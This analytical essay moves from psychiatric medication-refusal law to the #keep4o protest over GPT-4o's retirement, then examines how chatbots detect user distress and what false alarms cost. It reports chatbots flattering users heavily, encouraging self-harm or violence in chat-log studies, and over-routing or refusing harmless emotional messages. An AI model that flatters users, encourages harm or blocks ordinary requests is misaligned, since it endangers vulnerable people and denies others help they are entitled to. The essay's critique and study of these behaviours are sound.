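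The other explanation is that the reviews were mostly ceremonial. Hoge and colleagues suspected that judges still depended on doctors' opinions, because the courts upheld about as few refusals as the independent psychiatrists did. They also noticed that systems reviewing more patients tended to uphold more refusals, perhaps because more doubtful cases reached them. That cannot explain all the differences in the table, because Lima reviewed about the same share of patients as the independent psychiatrists but upheld about three times as many refusals. Having someone argue for the patient may have made a difference, though the hospitals' patients probably differed too.

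Neither explanation accounts for the refusals that never reached a judge. Other studies suggested that 10% to 35% of patients refuse medication, so at most about one refusal in five went to court in Massachusetts. New York also required court review, and *New York under the Rivers decision* found 473 applications in a year, about 1% of inpatient cases. Doctors had good reason to avoid court. At one forensic hospital in Massachusetts, a petition took about ten hours of a psychiatrist's time, and the hearing came four and a half months later. Staff there had expected 800 patients to need a hearing but filed only 98 petitions. If doctors took only their strongest cases to court, judges could have reviewed each case carefully and still sided with the hospital almost every time.

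In Virginia, psychiatrists could override a refusal without going to court, and they did so for every patient who kept refusing. Refusals there lasted 2.8 days on average. In Massachusetts, some refusers never took the drugs. The right to refuse therefore seems to have affected patients mainly before any hearing, by making it slow and expensive for hospitals to override them. Some patients probably avoided a drug they had good reason to dislike, while others probably stayed psychotic for months because nobody had time to file the papers. The Virginia refusers still spent longer in hospital than other patients and were more often violent, so court delays cannot be the only reason refusers do badly.

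To find out how many refusals were mistaken, researchers would need independent assessors to judge the capacity of every refuser, including those who never went to court, without knowing the treating doctor's opinion.

### Article 12 of the UN disability convention

The UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, adopted in 2006, raises a more basic objection to these tests. Article 12 says that disabled people have legal capacity "on an equal basis with others". In 2014 the committee that monitors the convention interpreted this to mean that states must stop making decisions for people on the ground that they lack mental capacity, and should instead help them decide for themselves. If nobody can work out what a person wants even after serious efforts, others should act on the best interpretation of the person's "will and preferences", not on their best interests.

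The committee argues that capacity tests discriminate. Doctors seldom question the capacity of a patient who agrees with them, and they are more likely to question the capacity of one who disagrees if that patient has a psychiatric diagnosis. Many psychiatrists and lawyers reply that abolishing the tests would abandon people whose illness has temporarily changed what they want. Several countries, including Canada and Australia, have declared that they understand Article 12 to allow decisions on someone's behalf as a last resort.

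The two sides are closer in some cases than this suggests. A Massachusetts judge who asks what a patient would have chosen is also trying to follow the patient's preferences. The hard case is someone like John, who says clearly what he wants during his mania but wanted something different a month earlier. The committee's standard does not settle which of these wishes is his will, while a capacity test at least gives a reason for choosing between them. An advance directive might also give a reason, with less need for a doctor's opinion, but many people never write one.

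### Where the law is going

England and Wales are making it harder to detain people under mental health law. The Mental Health Act 2025, which became law on 18 December 2025, grew out of a 2018 review led by the psychiatrist Simon Wessely, according to the Royal College of Psychiatrists' *Mental Health Bill (England and Wales) receives Royal Assent* (2026). The Act tightens the criteria for detention and limits the detention of people with autism or a learning disability who have no psychiatric disorder. Thalamos (2025), which sells software for Mental Health Act paperwork, also lists more frequent reviews and wider use of Advance Choice Documents, in which patients record their wishes beforehand. Doctors will still be able to override some of those wishes. Rethink Mental Illness' *The new Mental Health Act* says people who have experienced mental illness drove the reform from the start.

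*Will new Mental Health Act make much difference?* (2025), a post on a critical psychiatry blog, calls the Act a lost opportunity for a truly rights-based review. It is too early to tell how much difference the Act will make. According to Camden Council's *Mental Health Act 2025*, substantial changes are not expected before 2027, and staff must follow the old law until then.

In the United States, the law has been moving toward compulsion for some time. Brakel and Davis, who favored the change, reported in 2008 that doctors' authority to medicate unwilling patients had grown overall, and that courts increasingly reviewed these decisions only afterwards. More recently, some states have widened the grounds for commitment. A 2023 California law allows the commitment of people who cannot keep themselves safe or get necessary medical care, including when the cause is severe addiction. In 2025,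 New York made it easier to commit people who cannot meet their basic needs. That July, President Trump ordered federal officials to seek the reversal of court rulings that limit the commitment of homeless people with mental illness.

The state laws can comply with *O'Connor v. Donaldson*, which protects only people who can live safely outside an institution, but they give officials more room to decide that someone cannot. A man who sleeps on the street may refuse a shelter bed because he is too psychotic to see the danger he is in, or because somebody robbed him at the last shelter.

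## The protest against the removal of GPT-4o

A company can withdraw a chatbot model without a court's approval. Users who object can complain to the company or leave, and the company decides how to interpret their complaints. In August 2025 OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, one of the models behind its chatbot ChatGPT, and thousands of people protested. Some said they had lost a friend, while others complained about losing a tool they paid for. Some observers thought the intensity of the protest showed how dependent people had become on the model. If they were right, the protest was also a reason to remove it.

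### Removal, return and retirement

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024. According to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026), it was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. Many users liked its warm, chatty style. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5. The next day the chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that subscribers to the paid Plus plan could keep using GPT-4o, and that the company would "watch usage" when deciding how long to offer older models (post reproduced in Willison, 2025). GPT-4o was back within days. A second dispute began in September, when users noticed that ChatGPT moved some sensitive conversations to other models, whichever model they had chosen.

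On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, and it did. It said that newer models offered much of what people had liked about GPT-4o, and that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) estimated that this could mean about 100,000 people. Campaigners objected that most ChatGPT users have free accounts and could not choose GPT-4o at all. If one user in twenty had access, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those with access. That is still a small share, but it does not measure how much those people stood to lose.

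The campaign has continued. On 28 February, more than thirty people held a vigil outside OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI). By 11 October, 23,930 people had signed a petition to keep the model available. Only 472 had signed another asking OpenAI to release the model's weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so that others could run it. In July, a coalition led by an Austrian digital rights group also asked OpenAI to release the weights, or at least promise not to delete them. QbitAI reports that OpenAI has not replied. Its rival Anthropic had promised in November 2025 to keep the weights of its released models for as long as Anthropic exists.

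Developers can still use versions of GPT-4o through OpenAI's API, which lets them build software on its models. That access ends on 14 January 2027, according to Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026).

### What the protesters wrote

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) covers the first nine days of the protest. The paper appeared at CHI, a leading conference on how people use computers. Lai collected the 1,482 public English-language posts that 381 accounts made on X with the hashtag #keep4o from 6 to 14 August 2025. Two researchers read every post and marked which of ten themes it expressed.

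About 13% of the posts (192) showed what Lai calls instrumental dependency, mainly reliance on GPT-4o for work. One person had used it as a partner in a creative business and called losing it without notice "a huge blow". About 27% (402) showed emotional attachment. One of these users felt that their companion, Rui, was no longer Rui on another model. About 6% of the posts showed both.

The figure for work may be too high. Only 55 posts were coded for productivity, and one for relying on the model to make decisions. The other two codes that Lai's codebook lists under instrumental dependency are for feeling valued and understood and for one-sided emotional bonds, so at least 136 of the 192 posts must have qualified through those. The codebook also describes frustration when the model is unavailable as "withdrawal-like", although people also get frustrated when they lose an ordinary tool they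 rely on.

Lai then asked why private disappointment had turned into a collective protest about rights. A program searched the posts for set phrases and scored each post from 0 to 3 for how strongly it expressed a loss of choice. A post that only hinted at this loss, with a phrase such as "without warning", scored 1. The program also searched for language about rights ("consent", "user control") and relationships ("grief", "betrayal").

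| Score for loss of choice | Posts | With rights language | With relationship language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1: none, or only implied | 1,410 | 14.9% | 13.6% |
| 2: explicit ("no option", "can't choose") | 41 | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| 3: coercive ("forced", "yanked away") | 31 | 51.6% | 12.9% |

Posts that mentioned lost choice at all were 1.85 times as likely as other posts to use rights language (95% confidence interval 1.28 to 2.68), at 27.7% against 14.9%. For posts that scored 2 or 3 for lost choice, the ratio was 2.05 (1.42 to 2.97). Relationship language showed no clear link to lost choice, with ratios of 1.44 (0.91 to 2.28) for any mention and 1.12 (0.64 to 1.96) for scores of 2 or 3.

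Lai presents these as associations and acknowledges that people may exaggerate when they post in public. The 51.6% is 16 of 31 posts. The ten most active accounts wrote 28% of the posts, so treating each post as independent probably makes the intervals too narrow. The two measures also overlap in meaning, because someone who complains of being forced into a change is already close to claiming a right to refuse it. Lai kept the two lists of phrases separate, but the published examples include "removed without consent" for the highest score and "consent" for rights language.

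The program also missed about nine in ten of the posts in which human readers had found some loss of choice. Lai's accuracy figures imply that the readers found it in roughly 45% of all posts, compared with the 27% that showed attachment. The two scales were not designed for comparison, and the 45% includes posts that only hinted at a loss of choice, but the complaint was evidently widespread.

The #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) uses Lai's study to claim that a user whose agency is violated is twice as likely to join the resistance. Everyone in Lai's data had already joined, so the data cannot show what made people join.

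Wu studied a longer period and found a similar mix of reasons. Of 61,846 original posts in 38 languages up to March 2026, 22,879 gave a clear reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing the changes to it. Of these, 37% mentioned trust or an ongoing relationship, 31% the model's style, 29% users' rights and 28% the lack of an equivalent. A post could count towards two reasons. These figures are provisional because GPT-4o mini, a smaller model related to GPT-4o, classified the posts, and Wu has so far checked only how it coded the reasons, on 200 posts.

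### The users' own surveys

Some users collected their own evidence. *GPT-4o Community Impact Survey* (Duchesne and Xu, 2025) analysed 645 responses from December 2025. Of the GPT-4o users with a disability or health condition, 65% called the model a significant or essential aid. Among current users with such conditions, 90% had looked for a replacement, and 95% of those who looked found nothing adequate. Users with such conditions recalled their wellbeing rising by about four points on a ten-point scale while they had stable access to the model.

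Duchesne and Xu declare that they belong to the movement and benefit from GPT-4o themselves. Their sampling is a larger problem, because they found their respondents through the #keep4o hashtag and a forum for complaints about ChatGPT. If 1,000 people had used GPT-4o as an aid and 900 of them had switched to GPT-5 without trouble, those 900 would have little reason to follow the hashtag. A survey there would mostly reach the other 100, making it look as if almost nobody could replace the model. It would probably also miss people whom GPT-4o had harmed.

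Duchesne and Xu also compare the size of the benefit to that of antidepressants. But antidepressant trials compare people who take the drug with similar people who take a placebo, while the survey compared people who relied on GPT-4o more with people who relied on it less, and asked them to remember how they had felt before. The campaigners' press release adds that 47% of those using GPT-4o as an aid said their therapists viewed this positively, and none said their therapists viewed it negatively. These reports are reassuring if accurate, but nobody checked them with the therapists.

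In the surveys, some people gave specific, practical reasons for wanting the model. Autistic users, for instance, said they could write to it naturally without "translating". The surveys cannot show how common such users were or whether the model improved their lives.

### Dependence or a consumer complaint

Altman gave both readings of the protest in a single post in August 2025. Windows Central's *It Makes Me Uneasy* quotes him calling the sudden removal "a mistake" because people had depended on the older models "in their workflows". He also wrote that people's attachment to particular models felt stronger than to earlier technology. ACS's *OpenAI changing ChatGPT 5 after user backlash* quotes him further as saying that most users can tell reality from fiction or role-play, "but a small percentage cannot". Readers could easily conclude that the protesters belonged to this small percentage,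 though Altman did not say so.

The commentator Kellogg (2025) used the language of addiction, apparently half as a joke, in *instead of AGI we got.. gpt-4o withdrawal*. In November a member of OpenAI's technical staff who posts as "roon" called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned" (roughly, that it did not behave as its makers should want) and hoped it would die soon. In February 2026 Altman said that relationships with chatbots were something "we got to worry about more". Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed a psychologist who thought that "healthy and regulated" people might be fine without their favourite chatbot, but that some users might grieve. A psychiatrist in the same article considered attachment to a chatbot an ordinary human response, like attachment to a house or a car.

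The January retirement notice described the August protest as customer feedback. OpenAI wrote that some paying users had needed more time to move their work and preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth". One petition, *Demand OpenAI Preserve Permanent Access to GPT-4o for Paid Subscribers*, argued that paying users should be able to choose their model. In *Feedback on Deprecation of ChatGPT-4o Feb 17, 2026 API Endpoint*, a developer on OpenAI's forum reported that the proposed replacements refused more requests and used a narrower vocabulary, which anyone with access to the models could test.

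OpenAI's actions in August fit the consumer reading better. It restored the model within days, which it would be unlikely to have done if it had seen the protest purely as a symptom. OpenAI also says that the feedback shaped the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Its decision to retire GPT-4o anyway does not show that it had come to see the protesters as ill, because companies retire old products for many reasons.

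Many protesters nevertheless felt that people were treating them as patients. Wu counted 3,563 posts objecting to portrayals of users as, for example, addicted or delusional. But the campaigners sometimes reasoned in a self-confirming way too. In their press release, they condemned GPT-5.1 for being colder than GPT-4o, then described GPT-5.2's refusals as "cloaked in feigned empathy". No replacement could satisfy them if they took coldness as a sign of contempt and warmth as a sign of manipulation.

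Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, tried to test the complaint that newer models had lost their empathy. They ran 14 scripted emotional conversations five times each on three OpenAI models. Average empathy scores were almost identical, at 8.73 out of 10 for GPT-4o and 8.83 for GPT-5-mini. Keeman and Keeman suggest that the protest was grief over a lost attachment and "not a rational assessment of capability loss".

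Their results do not support so strong a conclusion. GPT-5-mini is a small model, and many protesters were comparing GPT-4o with larger GPT-5 models. An automated tool from Michael Keeman's own company did the scoring, with no human ratings to check it against. The pair also propose that GPT-4o's replies varied more, which gave users some unusually good moments to remember. If so, users had noticed a real difference, even if they used the wrong word for it.

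### Who else would have protested

Unhealthily dependent people probably protested more than others, because someone who talks to a model for hours every night has more to lose. The protest is therefore some evidence of dependence. But showing that a person's attachment is unhealthy would take further signs, such as neglecting sleep or friends and being unable to cut down. Lai's 27% measures the language of attachment in posts, not how many of the writers were worse off for using the model.

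Suppose, using invented numbers, that 400 of 10,000 regular users are unhealthily dependent and a quarter of them protest (100 people), while 2.5% of the other 9,600 protest (240 people). A protester is then about seven times as likely to be dependent as the average user (29% against 4%), so a company would be right to take notice. But treating the whole protest as a symptom would misjudge the roughly 70% of protesters who are not dependent.

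Nobody has measured the real rates, but there are signs that people who weren't dependent on the model would have protested too. Wu found 2,284 posts whose only stated reason was users' rights. *The Hidden Cost of Forced Deprecation*, a post on Google's developer forum, makes a similar complaint about Gemini 2.5 Pro. When OpenAI set a retirement date for GPT-5.6 in November 2026, its fans called this "painful" and said the replacement was worse (Blake, 2026, *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*). These complaints suggest that retiring a popular model annoys people in general. They are not conclusive, since people can become dependent on those models as well, and a dependent person can also sincerely believe in consumer rights.

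There is a good case for concern, because users' approval had already misled OpenAI about this model once. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, some expert testers felt in April 2025 that the behaviour of a planned GPT-4o update was "slightly off", but OpenAI released it because people who had tried it responded well. The update flattered users so heavily that the company withdrew it. A model that agrees with people will seem helpful to many of them whether or not it is, so their gratitude cannot show whether it did them good. An attached user may sincerely defend a harmful product. In Keeman and Keeman's tests, GPT-4o was also worse than GPT-5-mini at recognising a crisis, a fault that a user in crisis might never notice.

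Some of the evidence that GPT-4o caused harm is weaker than it sounds. The Human Line Project, a support group, has collected about 300 cases of chatbot-related delusions, most of them involving GPT-4o, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*. But GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for well over a year, so it would probably account for most cases even if it were no worse than other models, which is why the models should be compared by cases per user.

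A user who is dependent on GPT-4o can still be right about how OpenAI handled its removal. The campaigners say Altman had promised "plenty" of notice before any future retirement, and users got 15 days. Whether that broke a promise depends on what he said, not on the complainants' mental health.

### Exit, voice and reactance

Albert Hirschman's theory of exit and voice explains why people might protest loudly without being dependent. The economist argued in 1970 that people who are unhappy with an organisation can leave it (exit) or stay and complain (voice), and that they are more likely to complain when leaving is difficult. Lai argues that the #keep4o users had no real exit. Other companies could offer a chatbot but not GPT-4o, and some users had built their work or a long-running companion around that model. In Wu's larger sample, only 2.3% of posts were mainly about alternatives. Even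 so, Duchesne and Xu's survey included 124 people who had stopped using GPT-4o, and the campaigners threatened a mass cancellation before the February retirement.

The second theory is psychological reactance, which Jack Brehm described in 1966. People who feel that someone is taking away a freedom are motivated to get it back, and may resist even if they would hardly have used it. Research on software updates fits this, since people adapt better when they can opt in to a change than when a company imposes it. Reactance would also predict Lai's finding about words such as "forced". But Lai measured only words, and people angry for other reasons might have chosen the same ones. Reactance alone also seems a poor explanation for people who are still campaigning fourteen months later.

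The explanations can all be true of the same person, and each fits most of what happened. A dependent user, a customer with no good alternative and someone who resents being pushed around would all have complained in August 2025 and been pleased when GPT-4o returned.

When OpenAI next retires a model, it could learn more about why users object by varying how it makes the change. It might move some randomly chosen users to the new model at once and give others a switch that lets them go back for six months. If reactance is the main cause, the second group should complain much less, even if few of them ever use the switch. If users complain because leaving is hard, a tool for taking their saved history and custom instructions to another service should lead some of them to leave instead. The tool would not help people attached to GPT-4o itself. A blind comparison could show whether users can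 recognise their favourite model without its name and whether they still prefer it.

None of this would identify unhealthy dependence. That requires following people, with their consent, after they lose the model and comparing them with similar users who keep it. Distress in the first weeks would not settle much, because people are upset when they lose a useful aid as well as when they lose something that was harming them. How they were sleeping, working and seeing friends six months later would be more informative. If they were doing better than those who had kept GPT-4o, that would support the people who worried about dependence. Doing worse would support the protesters who said it had helped them.

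## Chatbots that look for signs of distress

Following GPT-4o's users for six months might show who was dependent on it, but it would not help someone in crisis tonight. OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, have therefore tried to judge users' state of mind during conversations. In September 2025 OpenAI began safety routing, which automatically passes a sensitive message to a more cautious model. By October Anthropic was adding a "long conversation reminder" to some users' messages, which included instructions to Claude to watch for signs of mental illness. Many users objected that nothing was wrong with them. Most were probably right, but the objection alone could not show that, because a person with a delusion would also say nothing was wrong.

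### Delusions, suicides and chat logs

*Chatbots Can Trigger a Mental Health Crisis* (Hart, August 2025) described reports of people whose breakdowns after long chatbot use led to lost jobs, involuntary psychiatric holds and arrests. James MacCabe, who studies psychosis at King's College London, told Hart that these people mostly had delusions, not the full range of psychotic symptoms. The psychiatrist John Torous doubted that a chatbot could cause psychosis in someone with no other risk factors, but added that people may not know they have any. Another psychiatrist, Nina Vasan, thought the biggest factor was the time people spent with chatbots, which for some was hours every day. These were clinical impressions, since there was no formal diagnosis and very little data.

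Some users have also died by suicide. Amaurie Lacey, 17, died in June 2025 after a chatbot reportedly gave him practical instructions, according to *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (Zhu, Coifman and Jin, 2026). Several families have sued over similar deaths. The Australian Psychological Society mentions one American family who allege that ChatGPT guided their teenager to take his own life.

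A lawsuit gives one side's account, so chat logs are better evidence of what chatbots do. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) covers 391,562 messages from the logs of 19 people who said that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic, for instance telling users that their ideas had grand implications, and more than 45% of all messages showed signs of delusion.

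Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56% of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated it in 10%. Users expressed violent thoughts towards others in 82 messages. The chatbot discouraged violence in 17% of these cases and encouraged it in a third.

Moore and colleagues chose these 19 people because they had reported harm, so the logs can show how such conversations go wrong but not how often they do. The logs also suggest that a detector would have had plenty of evidence, since someone who shows signs of delusion in message after message is much easier to spot than someone who sends one odd message.

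### What an alarm is worth

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated what share of its users showed possible signs of distress. The Decoder converted the shares into numbers of people, based on about 800 million weekly users.

| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
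| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The groups overlap, so their estimates can't be added together, and OpenAI warned that the estimates might change materially. The estimates also depend on what people type, so they miss someone who hears voices but only asks ChatGPT for recipes, and may include someone drafting a monologue for a deluded character.

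Rare conditions are hard to detect without many false alarms. Take a million users, of whom 0.07%, or 700, are psychotic or manic. Suppose a detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else (both accuracy figures are invented). It would raise 630 true alarms and 9,993 false ones, so only about 6% of the people it flags would be ill. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that "we have to tolerate some false positives" to catch a useful share of the real cases, and compares this to testing for a rare disease.

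The invented 1% false-alarm rate is probably too high for the system behind OpenAI's estimate. A detector that wrongly flagged 1% of users would have reported far more than 0.07% of them, unless OpenAI corrected for the detector's errors. If the false-alarm rate were 0.05%, there would be about 500 false alarms and 630 true ones, and 56% of the flagged people would be ill. The chance that a flagged person is ill therefore depends heavily on the false-alarm rate, which OpenAI did not give with its estimates.

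A system that has to react during a conversation has a harder task, because it judges messages one at a time and can make a mistake on each one. If it wrongly flagged one message in a thousand, and its mistakes were independent, someone who sent 50 messages in a week would have about a 5% chance of at least one false alarm.

### Safety routing

OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced a plan to switch ChatGPT to a reasoning model when the system detected signs of "acute distress", even if the user had selected a different model. Reasoning models work through a problem before answering, and OpenAI's tests had shown that they followed its safety guidelines more consistently.

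By the end of the month the scope had widened. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, wrote in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that the system might switch models when a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics". It decided separately for each message, and the switch was temporary. ChatGPT would say which model was active, but only if the user asked.

Emotional topics include much more than acute distress. A widow who wants help with a funeral speech may be coping well. A user called Lex tested the router and found that it often sent harmless emotional or personal messages to a stricter model, along with questions about the chatbot's persona or awareness. Others got similar results, according to The Decoder, and critics called the practice patronising and complained that OpenAI was not open about when and why it switched models. These tests cannot establish how often false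 alarms occur, because nobody knows how typical the messages were, but they suggest that the router was reacting to the subject of a message as well as to danger.

Turley compared the switch to the way ChatGPT already sent difficult questions to a reasoning model. On that view, routing does not diagnose the user, who loses nothing by getting a better answer. Some evidence supports this view in a real crisis. Clinicians who rated replies to difficult conversations found 39% to 52% fewer undesired answers from an updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. But OpenAI had picked conversations that were likely to go wrong, so the ratings cannot show whether the widow got a better speech. Even in a crisis, the right answer is partly a matter of opinion, since the clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

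*Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a later addition called "safety summaries", short notes about earlier warning signs that ChatGPT can use in later conversations. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and uses them only for serious concerns about suicide, self-harm or harm to others. This is sensible, because a question about medicines may look harmless without the previous night's conversation about wanting to die. In tests that spread the warning signs over several conversations, safe responses improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others.

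The notes could also mislead as the case files at St Elizabeths did. If a novelist asks about an overdose for a plot, the note carried into the next conversation could mention the overdose but not the novel. OpenAI scored the notes at 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy, so some of them contain mistakes. It found that adding the notes did not meaningfully change users' preferences in everyday chats. That is reassuring for most people, but it does not show how a mistaken note affects the user it describes. OpenAI does not mention any way for users to read or correct the notes.

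### Anthropic's long conversation reminder

Anthropic's reminder was a block of instructions that the company added to the end of the user's message when a conversation grew long. This did not involve detecting anything about the user. Anthropic explained in its system prompts, the standing instructions that Claude receives at the start of each conversation, that it added the reminder because Claude might forget its instructions over a long exchange.

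Much of the reminder was about flattery. Fitzgerald's *The Long Conversation Problem* quotes passages telling Claude not to begin by praising the user's question and to evaluate theories critically. This was reasonable, given how sycophantic the chatbots in the Stanford logs were. But the reminder also told Claude to look for signs of mania, psychosis, dissociation or "loss of attachment with reality". Conversation length is a sensible cue if Vasan is right about time. Still, most people who have long conversations with Claude are probably writing code or editing a book, and the instruction applied to them too.

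Users could read the reminder in the log of Claude's reasoning. Fitzgerald describes people who felt that Claude had begun to scan them for symptoms, and quotes one who said that every long conversation now turned into a discussion of how annoying the reminders were. He calls the psychological impact "immediate and devastating" but offers no measurements. He also claims that the reminder treated long conversations as inherently suspicious, which goes beyond the passages he quotes. The annoyance is still easy to understand, since a user whose ideas Claude had praised for hours would suddenly get criticism and could see that Claude was also checking them for psychosis.

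Fitzgerald wants Anthropic to hide such instructions from users, but also to ask for their consent and let them opt out. These demands conflict, because people cannot decline something they do not know about. Seeing the reminder was unpleasant, but it let users learn that Claude's tone had changed because the conversation was long, not because of anything they had said.

The system prompts of October 2025 had a more serious flaw. Anthropic told Claude to stay alert for "escalating detachment from reality" even when a conversation began with "seemingly harmless thinking". This instruction gave little weight to a sensible start, and Anthropic included none about users who simply thought Claude was wrong.

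Anthropic soon changed this in the prompt for a newer model, which appears in its *Indicaciones del sistema de Claude Opus 4.5* (2026). It removed the phrase about escalating detachment and added that reasonable disagreements with Claude "should not be considered detachment from reality". Anthropic marks its changes between versions, and the new sentence is unmarked, which suggests that it dates from November 2025.

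Later prompts go further. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (September 2026) tells Claude to avoid claims about a user's mental state, because it cannot verify what it hears, and not to name a diagnosis the user hasn't mentioned. Claude should still share its concerns if it notices signs of psychosis. It can follow both instructions by describing what worries it and suggesting a doctor. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (November 2026) keeps the sentence about disagreement and tells Claude to assume the user is a capable adult unless it suspects the user is a minor.

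Claude still has to decide which disagreements are reasonable, and people with true but unlikely stories can sound unreasonable. The November prompt also tells Claude to avoid "recounting or auditing the conversation" when raising a concern about someone's mental health. This may spare people a lecture, but a user who asks what prompted the concern may not get an answer specific enough to dispute. Patients' advocates in Victoria had the same trouble with tribunals that never defined insight.

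The reminder is still in use. Anthropic explains its purpose in the published prompts but does not include its text, so it is unclear whether the wording that upset people in 2025 has changed. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, Willison (2026) praises Anthropic for publishing its prompts, but he learned from Claude that Claude also receives blocks of unpublished instructions.

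Removing all such instructions would probably do harm. Anthropic reported in 2026 that two new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models did, and that changes to the system prompt largely fixed the problem. The same models rarely refused harmless requests.

### When objecting counts as a sign

The sentence about disagreement guards against a mistake that gets worse with repetition. If 60% of the ill people among the 10,623 whom the invented detector flagged object to the flag, compared with 30% of the well ones, there are 378 ill objectors and 2,998 well ones. An objector then has an 11% chance of being ill, up from 6% for everyone flagged, while someone who does not object has a 3.5% chance. Objecting is a sign of illness in this example, but nearly nine in ten objectors are well.

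If the user objects again, the estimate should stay near 11%, because people who are sure that a flag is wrong will say so every time it comes up, whether they are ill or well. A system that treated each objection as new evidence of the same strength would double the odds of illness each time, so its estimate would rise from 11% to 20%, then 34%, and pass 50% at the fourth objection. A company that made this error would conclude that its most persistent complainers were mostly ill, much as the Soviet instruction of 1970 did with people who wrote endless complaints. If the company then used its complainers as confirmed cases to train a new detector, the detector would learn to flag complaints.

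Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has said that it scores objections in this way, but something similar could happen unintentionally. A router that detects emotion might also reroute an angry message about being rerouted.

### How people take refusals and referrals

Researchers have argued about what these interventions do to people more than they have measured it. In *Even GPT Can Reject Me*, Ni and Yang (2025) propose the term "abrupt refusal secondary harm" for the distress a chatbot causes when a safety rule suddenly cuts off an emotional conversation. They describe an anonymous user who felt "100% unconditional empathy" from a chatbot until an automated warning interrupted and left the user distressed and isolated. Others they quote found refusals "arbitrary" or said they had to "fight with AI to get empathy".

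Therapists have a duty not to drop a client without warning, so the comparison is worth taking seriously. But one anonymous post cannot show that a refusal caused lasting harm, or that the person would have been better off if the chatbot had continued. Ni and Yang present their idea as a hypothesis for others to test.

Many of the campaigners for GPT-4o objected to being treated as irrational, and Fitzgerald's article makes the same complaint about Claude. These complaints are good evidence of resentment, which is a real harm, but they do not show that anyone's health got worse.

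Some users want more interference. Zhu and colleagues analysed posts from two Reddit forums, one about the dangers of AI and one for people who feel addicted to chatbots. Difficulty with self-control was the most common kind of problem, and 153 posts were mainly about relapse, recovery and support. People join a forum about addiction because they want to stop, so they are not typical users, but they may be hoping for a prompt to take a break.

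Reminding users that they are talking to a machine may not help much. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) examines 3,930 Reddit posts that probably came from teenagers, judging by details such as mentions of school and parents. Many of the posters found comfort in AI companions, and many described depending on them. Knowing that the companion was artificial did not protect them from guilt or grief.

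Chatbots usually respond to a crisis by giving a helpline number. Moore and colleagues doubt that this is enough, because many of the people in their logs had repeated crises while talking to a chatbot. In its constitution for Claude, which describes the character it wants the model to have, Anthropic also argues that a rule to always recommend professional help might teach Claude to care more about "covering myself" than about the person it is talking to.

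Ni and Yang suggest a gentler procedure. The chatbot would explain its limits before any crisis, acknowledge what the person feels, describe the safety rule in plain words and offer two to four options. It would also say that the limits come from its design and not from anything the user did, which is a good way to avoid blaming someone for a false alarm. But their checklist also includes "exploring and reducing resistance" to seeking help. Someone may refuse to ring a helpline because a previous call went badly, which is information about the helpline. For this case, Anthropic's September prompt instructs Claude to acknowledge the bad experience without agreeing that all future help will be the same.

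A company could test these ideas by randomly assigning different wordings to users it had flagged for the same reasons. If it asked them a week later, with their consent, how they felt and whether they had sought help, it would learn much more than it can from complaints.

### What a false alarm costs

The Supreme Court's reasoning in *Addington v. Texas* suggested an arithmetic for confinement that also applies to chatbots. When 6% of flagged people are ill, there are about 16 false alarms for every true one. A response is then worthwhile only if it helps an ill person at least 16 times as much as it hurts a well one. At the lower false-alarm rate of 0.05%, a response could be worthwhile even if it hurt a well person slightly more than it helped an ill one.

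| Response | What a wrongly flagged person loses | How they can correct the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| A question | A moment, and perhaps some patience | By answering |
| An offer of help | The same, plus the feeling that the chatbot thinks they are ill | By declining, if the chatbot then drops the subject |
| A silent switch of model | The model they chose, for at least one message | Only by noticing and asking |
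| A report to others | Privacy, and possibly someone's trust | Only afterwards |

People readily accept a question if its tone is right. In OpenAI's sample reply to a user who believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts, ChatGPT says plainly that this is impossible, then asks which part is most frightening. Anthropic is more wary of questions, and tells Claude to express concern and offer resources in a suspected crisis rather than ask "safety assessment questions".

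Even trivial unwanted care can be a nuisance. Fortune (2026) reported on Claude's habit of telling users to go to sleep. One possible explanation was that Claude was ending conversations that had nearly reached their maximum length. If so, the advice was not a response to signs of tiredness, and a user who replied that they weren't tired was right.

Switching models silently does little harm to each person, but it deprives OpenAI of corrections. If ChatGPT told the widow that a more cautious model had answered because her message mentioned death, she could reply that she was writing a speech. If she never finds out about the switch, OpenAI cannot count it as a false alarm.

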